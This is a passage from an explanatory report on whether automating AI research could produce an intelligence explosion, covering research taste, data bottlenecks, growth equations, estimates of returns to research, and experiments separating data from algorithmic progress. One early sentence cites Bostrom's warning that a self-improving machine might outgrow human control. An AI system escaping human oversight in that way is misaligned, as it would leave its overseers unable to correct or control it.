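The choice of experiments may be the hardest of Sourbut's three factors to improve quickly in a new field. It depends partly on reasoning and planning, but also on research taste, which he thinks people acquire mostly through practice in a particular field. Young animals evolved an instinct for play, which teaches them to control their bodies and deal with others, but nobody evolved an instinct for which tests would reveal most about a new material. Some general habits carry over between fields, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, but experts who change fields almost always need time to learn the new one before they can contribute.

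Taste can also go out of date as a field advances, because intuitions that once led to good experiments become less useful. This happens especially fast in AI. Even an AI system that excelled at AI research would still need experience of chemistry to choose good chemistry experiments.

In an exchange with Sourbut, Davidson objected that an intelligence explosion requires experience only of AI research. If the resulting system had somewhat better sample efficiency than people, it could then gain, in less than a year, as much experience of chemistry as a human expert has. Copies of an AI system can also learn from one another's work. If advancing a field by one step takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might experience ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

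Sourbut agreed with much of this, though he pointed out that people learn from their colleagues' experiments too. His main reservation was about where an AI system would get its experience. It could quickly absorb published work and interviews with experts, but he thought this would probably leave it short of the best current researchers, because taste goes out of date quickly. To go further, it would need contact with new experiments through robots, sensors or people wearing headsets. He saw no limit to what it could learn this way, but expected the process to be slower and harder to start. He thought AI might surpass the best human taste within a year in software and cybersecurity, and perhaps in parts of chemistry and biology with good simulations. He was unsure about most other fields.

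Despite their different starting points, both think AI systems could get better at choosing experiments by learning from large numbers of them. Many experiments in AI research run entirely on computers, so Sourbut's account of taste leaves room for rapid acceleration in that field. The two men disagree more about how soon the same systems would master fields where experience is harder to obtain.

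One way to obtain the data is to put AI systems to work throughout the economy. Reed credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". AI systems would learn while doing many different jobs and combine what they learned across all their copies, so each copy could benefit from work it had never done. This would require models that keep learning on the job, which is partly a problem of software design.

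Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that AI companies' behaviour suggests they don't expect models that can learn on the job soon. The companies put effort into teaching models particular skills in advance, such as making presentation slides, which would make less sense if a model could soon pick them up at work. Patel accepts that for common tools such as web browsers, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but he thinks people underestimate how much knowledge is particular to one company or task. That kind of experience accumulates only as the work gets done. Combining it across copies gives a model more results to learn from, but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner.

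## The case that dependence on data will prevent an explosion

If an AI system learns mainly from data, it can improve only as fast as it gets useful data. Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut expect better systems to get that data faster. Others conclude from the same dependence on data that progress will be slow.

### Benthall's model of resistance

The most general version of the argument comes from Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that a machine able to improve itself might quickly outgrow human control. Bostrom summarised the process in an equation:

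*dI/dt = O/R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving it, and *R* is its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Bostrom gave no units for these, so the equation helps people reason about self-improvement but can't produce a forecast.

Once the system works on itself, the total effort is *αI* from the system plus *β* from outside researchers. If resistance stays at a constant *k*, then *dI/dt = (αI + β)/k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that resistance might also rise, for example because a system finds the easiest improvements first. If resistance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off, because a system twice as intelligent puts in about twice the effort against about twice the resistance.

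Benthall chose the straight line only as an illustration. If resistance rises more slowly than effort, progress still accelerates. He therefore looked at how hard it would be to improve one ability, prediction. He chose it because becoming more intelligent in any field requires getting better at predicting what happens there.

His ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule, *P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D)*, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*. *P(H)*, the starting probability, is called the prior. For example, a researcher might know that one in ten edits to a training program helps, and that a short test gives a good result for 80% of helpful edits and 20% of useless ones. After one good result, the probability that an edit helps rises from 10% to 31%.

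Benthall listed four ways to improve such a predictor. It could calculate more accurately, but 31% is already the correct answer. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but the prior is by definition the probability it assigns before it has learned anything, so it has no basis for choosing a better one. Finally, it could get more informative data. A second good result would raise the probability to 64%, and further tests could bring it as close to certainty as the researcher likes.

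Only data, then, have no internal limit. But the system has to interact with the world to get them, and Benthall listed the resistance of data collection as "unknown" because it depends on the system's surroundings. He argued that if better data and hardware become steadily harder to find, the chance of an explosion could be negligible. He did not consider this argument decisive, and it isn't, because it depends on how hard data are to collect, the one quantity his analysis leaves open.

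### How much room the ceilings leave

A ceiling limits only systems that are near it, and today's models are nowhere near Benthall's ideal predictor, which would have to weigh every possible hypothesis exactly. They may not even come close to people in how efficiently they learn from data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, a difference he puts at close to a millionfold.

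One objection is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound. Patel accepts that counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of units, but notes that people who are blind or deaf take in much less data and are just as intelligent.

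Making today's models bigger would close little of this gap. Patel's evidence is the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of many training runs:

*error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. In a model that makes the best use of its compute, the two are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, so the data term could almost double without raising the total. Because error falls slowly as data increase, the model could then reach the same error with about a tenth of the data. That would still not be enough to match people, which would take a different learning algorithm. Redesign therefore has plenty of room to improve models before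 reaching Benthall's limits.

Nobody knows how far beyond people those limits lie. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses one estimate, also based on Chinchilla, in which an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's learns for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate.

Benthall's claim about the prior is also weaker in practice than in theory, because a real system brings experience from elsewhere to each new problem. An AI system might have learned from thousands of earlier edits that edits of a certain kind help half the time. One good test result would then raise its confidence to 80%, higher than the researcher who started from 10% reached after two. If Benthall counted the earlier edits as data, he could keep his fixed prior, but data from past problems would then reduce the need for data on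 new ones, and resistance might fall as the system gained experience. How far it fell would depend on how much the problems had in common.

### Delay and prevention

Slow data collection can affect a feedback loop in quite different ways. Suppose again that successive steps in AI progress would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months if collecting data took no time.

If developers need six months to collect data before the first step and can reuse the data afterwards, the steps take 18, 9 and 6.75 months. The explosion starts later but is otherwise unchanged. If every step needs six months of new data collection, the steps take 18, 15 and 12.75 months. Progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than six months, so the pace never exceeds three times that of the first step. If collection takes six months for the first step and three months longer with each step after that, the steps take 18,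 18, 18.75 and about 20 months. Progress then never accelerates, although the system keeps getting better at everything except collecting data.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed argues that AI models get good at what they can practise, and that companies have nothing for them to practise on in most kinds of work. Davidson distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. Coverage is poor when the data don't show a skill at all, and this is Reed's main worry. The internet has a lot of writing about negotiation, for example, but very few step-by-step records of people negotiating. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training on writing about other kinds of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

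He doesn't think higher sample efficiency would solve this, because even a vastly more efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist. He asks how well AI would code today if there had never been an internet, and guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other jobs now lack data in the way coding would have without the internet.

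However, the relevant data are rarely completely absent. Medical students learn a lot from textbooks before they treat anyone, and an AI system that learned as well as they do could do the same. Reed's argument is stronger where nobody could have the data yet. Transformer notes that even people can't reliably predict how to run a company successfully for decades, and that some of what an AI system would need to know depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed adds that customers reveal what they want by how they respond to real products. A simulation can't supply that information, because whoever built it would already need to know it. He calls this a "Hayekian" point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first.

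Reed expects the same problem within AI development, which involves writing code but also coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that even then, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would need more time to learn how to use the data. Delays like these account for the several extra years he predicts. But a software intelligence explosion, by definition, doesn't require more chips, so the TSMC example is more relevant to automating chip production than to automating AI research.

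Reed argues that dependence on data will delay superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. He expects companies to reach it by deploying their models across the economy, or by building their own factories and recording the workers. The first route requires customers to let AI companies train on their data, and Forethought notes that these companies now win business customers by promising never to do so. Davidson expects many firms to agree eventually if only they can use the resulting model, though models would learn more slowly that way than if firms pooled their data.

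In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise limits outside the AI system. Transformer cites their case study of self-driving cars, in which safety and practical constraints stretched a process like AlphaZero's from hours to decades. Their argument is closest to the case in which every step takes a minimum amount of time. It applies most strongly to work that people have to test in public, and much less to AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

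### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Lambert reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about acceleration for different reasons. In Interconnects in March 2026, he accepted that models were becoming central to developing their successors. But he wrote that an explosion would also require each model to bring larger gains than the last, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. He expected friction to prevent this, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Benthall's equation also gives linear progress when resistance rises in step with effort.

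Automated research works best on a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also expects people to keep control of research budgets worth billions of dollars, so AI systems would still have to wait for human decisions. These problems, along with the repetition he expects among thousands of similar agents, would slow progress even if data were plentiful.

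Lambert is not especially worried about data. In another Interconnects post, he rejected Patel's view that AI must learn on the job as people do, arguing that developers could get something indistinguishable from that by continuing to scale their systems. But his first objection overlaps with Reed's, since both doubt that scores on convenient tests show which model is better at real work.

This kind of friction may not be permanent. The research group Epoch AI modelled limits on how much research can usefully happen in parallel, and found that the outcome depends partly on how quickly new technology raises those limits. Lambert expected the "lossy" period to last a few years. He comes closer than other recent sceptics to saying that progress will not accelerate, but he doesn't say that it never will.

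### Expert demonstrations, and Patel's change of mind

In mid-2026, Patel argued that today's methods need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. A model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from reinforcement learning. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in ten million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly give it none, and someone has to show it what to do.

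According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce worked examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Even polishing Word documents has its own specialists. Some expertise is also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds exercises AI developers use to train models. He told Transformer that exercises in resisting attacks on AI models depend on a few top specialists, and that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

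Patel also pointed out that openly available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He inferred that data drive most progress, because competitors can copy much of a model's training data by querying it but can't copy its training tricks that way. The inference is weak, because ideas spread by other means. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had suggested that companies might keep up by hiring each other's staff or hearing rumours.

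In that essay, Patel also expected diminishing returns from learning on the job. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn little that the others had not. This was a reason to expect gradual gains from deployment, but not a permanent limit. He still expected human-level AI within a decade or two.

Patel changed his mind in November 2026. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics had persuaded him that it could solve a great many well-defined research problems without learning as people do. He thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because developers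 care whether a new method works and seldom need a theory to explain why.

Patel (2026) still believes that data matter a great deal. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that data for the first stage of training improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples. They did this without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might be able to do it too. That weakens the argument that training text will run short. It does less to answer his earlier argument about expert demonstrations, which matter most in later stages of training.

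Patel also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. This counts against Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress, although a single doubling could be a one-off gain from automating engineering work.

It is much less informative about Reed's argument. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while many sceptics expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI systems need data from other fields. He finds it plausible that poorly defined tasks would hold AI back at that stage, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a side.

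## When a feedback loop accelerates, and when it fades

If a company's AI research doubles in speed, the doubling could be a one-off gain or the first of many, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next. One equation can describe this for both new code and new data, with Yudkowsky's reinvested interest and Benthall's rising resistance as special cases.

### How growth depends on its own results

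Let *A* be a measure of how good an AI system is. The simplest way to describe a feedback loop is to make the rate of improvement depend on a power of *A*:

*dA/dt = kA^p*

The constant *k* sets the overall speed, and the power *p* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If *p* is 1, a system twice as good improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's example. If *p* is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one, which is the result Benthall got when resistance rose in step with effort. In general, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before.

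| Power *p* | Shape of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2 times |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square of time | 1.4 times |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | 0.7 times |

The equation also separates two kinds of obstacle. A handicap that makes every step take 1.5 times as long, like Davidson's constant paradigm tax, lowers *k* but does not change *p*. A handicap that grows as the system improves lowers *p* and can turn acceleration into a slowdown.

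When *p* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With *p* at 1.5 and a first doubling of one year, they would take about 41 months in total. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Some physical limit would stop the growth first, but the curve could still describe progress well over a very large range of capabilities.

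Whether growth looks exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. But Ord shows that switching to a logarithm can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

### What determines the power

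To estimate *p*, researchers usually start from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this model, technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing too:

*dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)*

For AI, *A* is the quality of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant that measures how productive that labour is. The power *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a *β* of 1, each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the last.

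Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, then doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many copies. With compute *C*, this gives *L = CA*, and the equation becomes:

*dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)*

In a software intelligence explosion *C* stays roughly fixed, so the first equation applies again, with *p* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates when *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently when the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ/β*, are above 1. In the long run, each doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of software quality. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, *r* was about 1.7 when the number of papers needed for each doubling rose by half every time, and about 0.6 when it tripled.

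The equation can also describe a data loop if *L* is the amount of useful experience a system gathers each month. A coding model that practises on problems with automatic tests can make twice as many attempts once it runs twice as efficiently, so *L* still rises with *A*. A medical model that learns from a fixed number of patients can't gather more experience by running more efficiently. Unless it learns more from each patient, the power falls to 1 − *β*, and the loop fades.

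### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. As proxies, they used published papers for research effort and the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level for software quality. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three subfields. But Chan and colleagues report wide 90% ranges for these estimates. The range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, and the ranges for the other two subfields go down to 0.7 and 0.4.

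Chan and colleagues worked out what the central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so the power is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

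By then the model is close to its singularity, since all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months. The result depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is surprising given how much work large groups duplicate. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

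Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort at OpenAI directly. From late 2022 to 2025, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency for language models improved about threefold a year. With a two-thirds weight on compute, these figures give an *r* just below 1. The more recent doubling time of 4.5 months, equivalent to slightly more than a sixfold improvement a year, raises *r* to about 1.6 in the same calculation. Under one standard assumption about how well labour can replace compute, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three, which puts them below 1.

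The true value of *r* could be higher or lower. Language-model research has borrowed ideas from other fields, including a way of connecting layers that came from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, counting it would raise *r*. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. But compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on larger computers. The growth model was designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that multiplies within months.

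The most serious reason for a lower figure is Davidson's concern, in his Forethought essay, that some algorithmic improvements depended on growing training compute. If algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with compute held constant, Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, entirely below the threshold of 1. At the low end of their range, *r* would fall below 1 if more than a sixth of past progress depended on growing compute, but at the high end it would stay above 1 even if almost half did.

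### More researchers or better ones

Treating efficiency gains as additional researchers simplifies the mathematics but leaves out much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. He thinks it may give a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

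*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual model for treating more researchers as equivalent to better ones. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates efficiency gains from capability gains. Efficiency gains give a developer more research labour from the same compute, much as population growth would. Capability gains increase the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Developers could in principle estimate the strength of each by comparing its growth with the growth of research inputs.

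The distinction matters especially for data loops, which often produce a model that can do something new rather than a version of an existing model that needs less compute. Estimates of *r* based on training efficiency may miss much of that benefit. Chan and colleagues account for capability by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. They note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case their model would undervalue capability gains.

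### A fading loop can still be fast

If *r* is below 1, progress slows over time, but it could start from a much faster pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Models have used around half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI systems became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million expert researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

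Nobody knows how much a workforce that size would speed up research. Suppose research immediately became ten times as fast, and each doubling then took 20% longer than the one before. The first doubling would take about two weeks instead of the current 4.5 months, and the first six would take 4.5 months in total, compared with 27 months at today's pace.

This would arguably be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, since it compresses more than two years of progress into months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. It also defines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. A loop with an *r* below 1 meets neither of the paper's definitions, however fast it is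 at the start.

### Four sources of friction

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow a software intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The growth equation includes only the first, through *λ* and *β*. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, so diminishing returns are likely in AI too. The estimates of *r* suggest that a growing AI workforce could overcome them.

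The equation treats labour as the only research input that grows, so it leaves out shortages of compute or data. The authors find mixed evidence on compute. They expect that after 2028 people will add text to the internet too slowly to sustain even today's pace of AI improvement. They think this shortage will matter less in AI research, where feedback is quick, than in fields such as biology.

For now, companies can also buy better data from human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI training. Davidson expects a one-time slowdown when AI systems surpass such experts, after which progress could accelerate again from a lower speed.

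Hard-to-automate tasks undermine the assumption that AI supplies all the labour. If AI does nine-tenths of a project a thousand times faster, but people do the last tenth at the old speed, the whole project is only about ten times faster. People's share of the work therefore has to keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating.

In the growth equation, a better system starts contributing to research as soon as it improves, but a real developer has to finish training a model before that model can help build the next one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much delays from long processes like this would slow an explosion.

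### The time each pass takes

Ord shows that delays can change the shape of growth as well as its speed. He compares the feedback loop to a microphone placed too close to a speaker. The sound rises in steps, though it seems smooth, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. At 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, while in AI development the steps can last months.

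If every pass around the loop takes the same time, only a finite number of passes can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become. Ord proves that for a singularity to occur, the passes must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit.

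A feedback loop can reach a singularity only if the total time for all its passes is finite. If the first pass takes a year and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years, and adding the same small amount of capability on each pass is enough for a singularity. If the passes instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their length still approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each pass brings an astronomical improvement.

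A minimum delay, such as the time needed for a physical test, can easily prevent this. Suppose the first pass takes 12 weeks and each later pass takes 80% as long as the one before. The first five passes take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 weeks, and infinitely many passes would be finished within 60 weeks. Now suppose every pass includes a physical test that takes at least four weeks. The sixth pass would otherwise have taken 3.9 weeks, so it and every later pass take four. Only nine passes are complete by week 60, and the total time grows without limit as passes are added.

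Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity. If each four-week pass doubles capability, growth is exponential and the system becomes about 8,000 times as capable in a year. If successive passes instead multiply capability by 2, 3, 4 and so on, growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity. Ord considers this faster growth much more likely than a singularity, because AI developers could plausibly make each improvement larger than the last but probably couldn't reduce generation times to almost nothing.

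Generation times vary widely across the parts of AI development. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that directs how a model carries out a task, in seconds. Improving the methods used in the first stage of training takes months, and developing a new technology for printing chips can take decades. The fastest loop won't necessarily set the overall pace. Ord expects a system that only rewrites its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside stays the same. Both redesign and data loops therefore have fast parts that can stall until the slower parts catch up.

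Ord finds it plausible that each pass through the loop would improve a system by a fixed proportion, even after generation times stop shrinking. If so, an explosion might have several phases. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential but remains rapid. Eventually it levels off, and a lack of training data is one possible reason.

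Recent growth alone would not show which path a system was on. Ord gives the example of a system whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the system would never reach a singularity, even though its early growth looks like the start of one. A measured *r* above 1 is evidence that progress will accelerate, but it covers only the range of capabilities that researchers have observed. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

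### Linking software and hardware

The calculations so far hold hardware fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* argues that acceleration is more likely if AI also improves chip technology and chip production, because each loop can support the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically, using an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

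Two feedback loops that would each fade can accelerate together. Suppose that doubling research labour eventually leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Each gain is less than one doubling, so either loop would fade on its own. But the amount of AI research labour depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so the doublings add up to 1.2. This is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates. In this example, the software loop would fade on fixed hardware, but a moderately strong hardware loop is enough to make progress accelerate.

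Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes faster than exponential when the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't change this conclusion if automation spreads quickly enough.

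The simulation suggests that fully automating software research could have large effects even if the rest of the economy changes little at first. Ord's result is a reason not to take the simulation's singularity literally, since chip factories take years to build and hardware generation times are unlikely to approach zero. Six years is also much longer than the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculated, although they assumed a higher *r* for software and no other bottlenecks.

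An economic loop could also support data collection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a version in which higher output pays for more data and compute, so a shortage of either is less of a constraint. With more money, a company could run many physical experiments at once and learn more from each pass around the loop, but it still couldn't start the next pass until the slowest experiment it needed had finished.

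## Whether past AI progress came from data or from algorithms

Most estimates of *r* depend on algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers seldom measure it directly. They compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement larger training runs could have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. But the rest also includes gains from better training data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion project this combined progress into a future with fixed hardware, so they depend on how much of it came from data and how much from algorithms.

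### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Algorithmic progress, as usually defined, includes gains from better data. If a developer matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, that counts as threefold algorithmic progress whether its engineers found a better learning algorithm or kept the old one and removed the worst of the training text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality among the sources of these gains and notes that people often call the total "algorithmic progress". *My picture of the present in AI* instead counts extra spending on data separately, and puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress.

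The estimated rate also depends on what researchers include. A widely used 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers only the first stage of training, is about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by including post-training and measuring how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. In a February 2026 review of such estimates, Epoch AI gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

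The review expressed doubt that new algorithms alone could produce gains this large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggested that better data explain much of the difference, and that a few older inventions became more valuable as training runs grew.

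### Training old models on new data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most past AI progress came from data. He wanted forecasters to treat data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms, because he could think of few purely algorithmic changes in recent years that had made a large difference. His main example compared Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, though he considered the two models' architectures and training methods practically identical. He attributed nearly all of the improvement to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and more closely match the skills that developers want and test.

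Millidge also pointed to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he thought most of that revenue came from large AI developers. He admitted that he was relying mainly on his experience in the field. He also recognised that some of the measured progress comes from training models on material that resembles the tests. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for that.

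He proposed a simple experiment to settle the question. Researchers would hold compute fixed, train an old design and a new one on both old and new data, and see where the gains came from. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

Dwarkesh Patel published almost exactly this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one public dataset and one published model recipe (an architecture with its learning algorithm and settings). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, drew on much larger collections of web pages, and its makers trained a separate program to select the pages likely to improve a model.

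The experimenters trained combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best, since the same compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. They ranked the results by scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Ranking by prediction error would have been unfair, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

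They then converted scores into compute multipliers. The multiplier for a new dataset is the compute budget used with the old dataset divided by the smallest budget that produces the same score with the new one. At 10^19 operations, the 2025 data had a multiplier of 12.0, so a model trained on it could match the old score with about 8 × 10^17 operations. The 2025 recipe had a multiplier of only 3.7.

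| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute saving over six years | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Dataset | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The data multiplier is 3.24 times the model multiplier, but that ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because savings compound. The 12.0-fold saving from data is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and the 3.7-fold saving from models is about 1.9, so data supplied roughly two-thirds of the doublings.

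The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent in their effect on test scores, so a newer recipe generally did not need a newer dataset to be useful. The experimenters paired every recipe with every dataset at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations. A simple rule, in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points, accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes chance variation, which could be large because they trained each pair only once.

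The compute savings combine less neatly. If they were fully independent, using both improvements would cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 times 3.7, or about 44. The measured saving of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. One possible reason is that a model with both improvements reaches the old score with much less compute, and each improvement may help less at that smaller scale.

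### Why larger models could give a different answer

Patel doubts that the same split holds for leading models. The benefit of better filtering could shrink as models grow. Junk in the training data does a lot of harm to a small model because it can't store much, but a large model has room to spare and may learn what it needs despite the junk. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model might have to train on what remains dozens of times, which works less well than training once on a bigger, somewhat worse dataset.

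Better recipes could bring larger benefits in larger training runs, because much research on model design aims to make very large runs possible. As runs get bigger, the weights can start changing uncontrollably, memory can run out, and moving data between thousands of chips can take too long. A design change that prevents these failures may not help a small run that would have succeeded anyway. The experiment also used the same short passages and the same method of splitting text into tokens throughout, so it did not measure improvements to either.

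The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly cover ordinary English prose and very little about patents or code. Coding tests might have reversed the ranking. One newer recipe also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it predicted unseen text better. The experiment supports Millidge's bet, but only for small models, easy tests and the first stage of training.

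### Old inventions that gain value with scale

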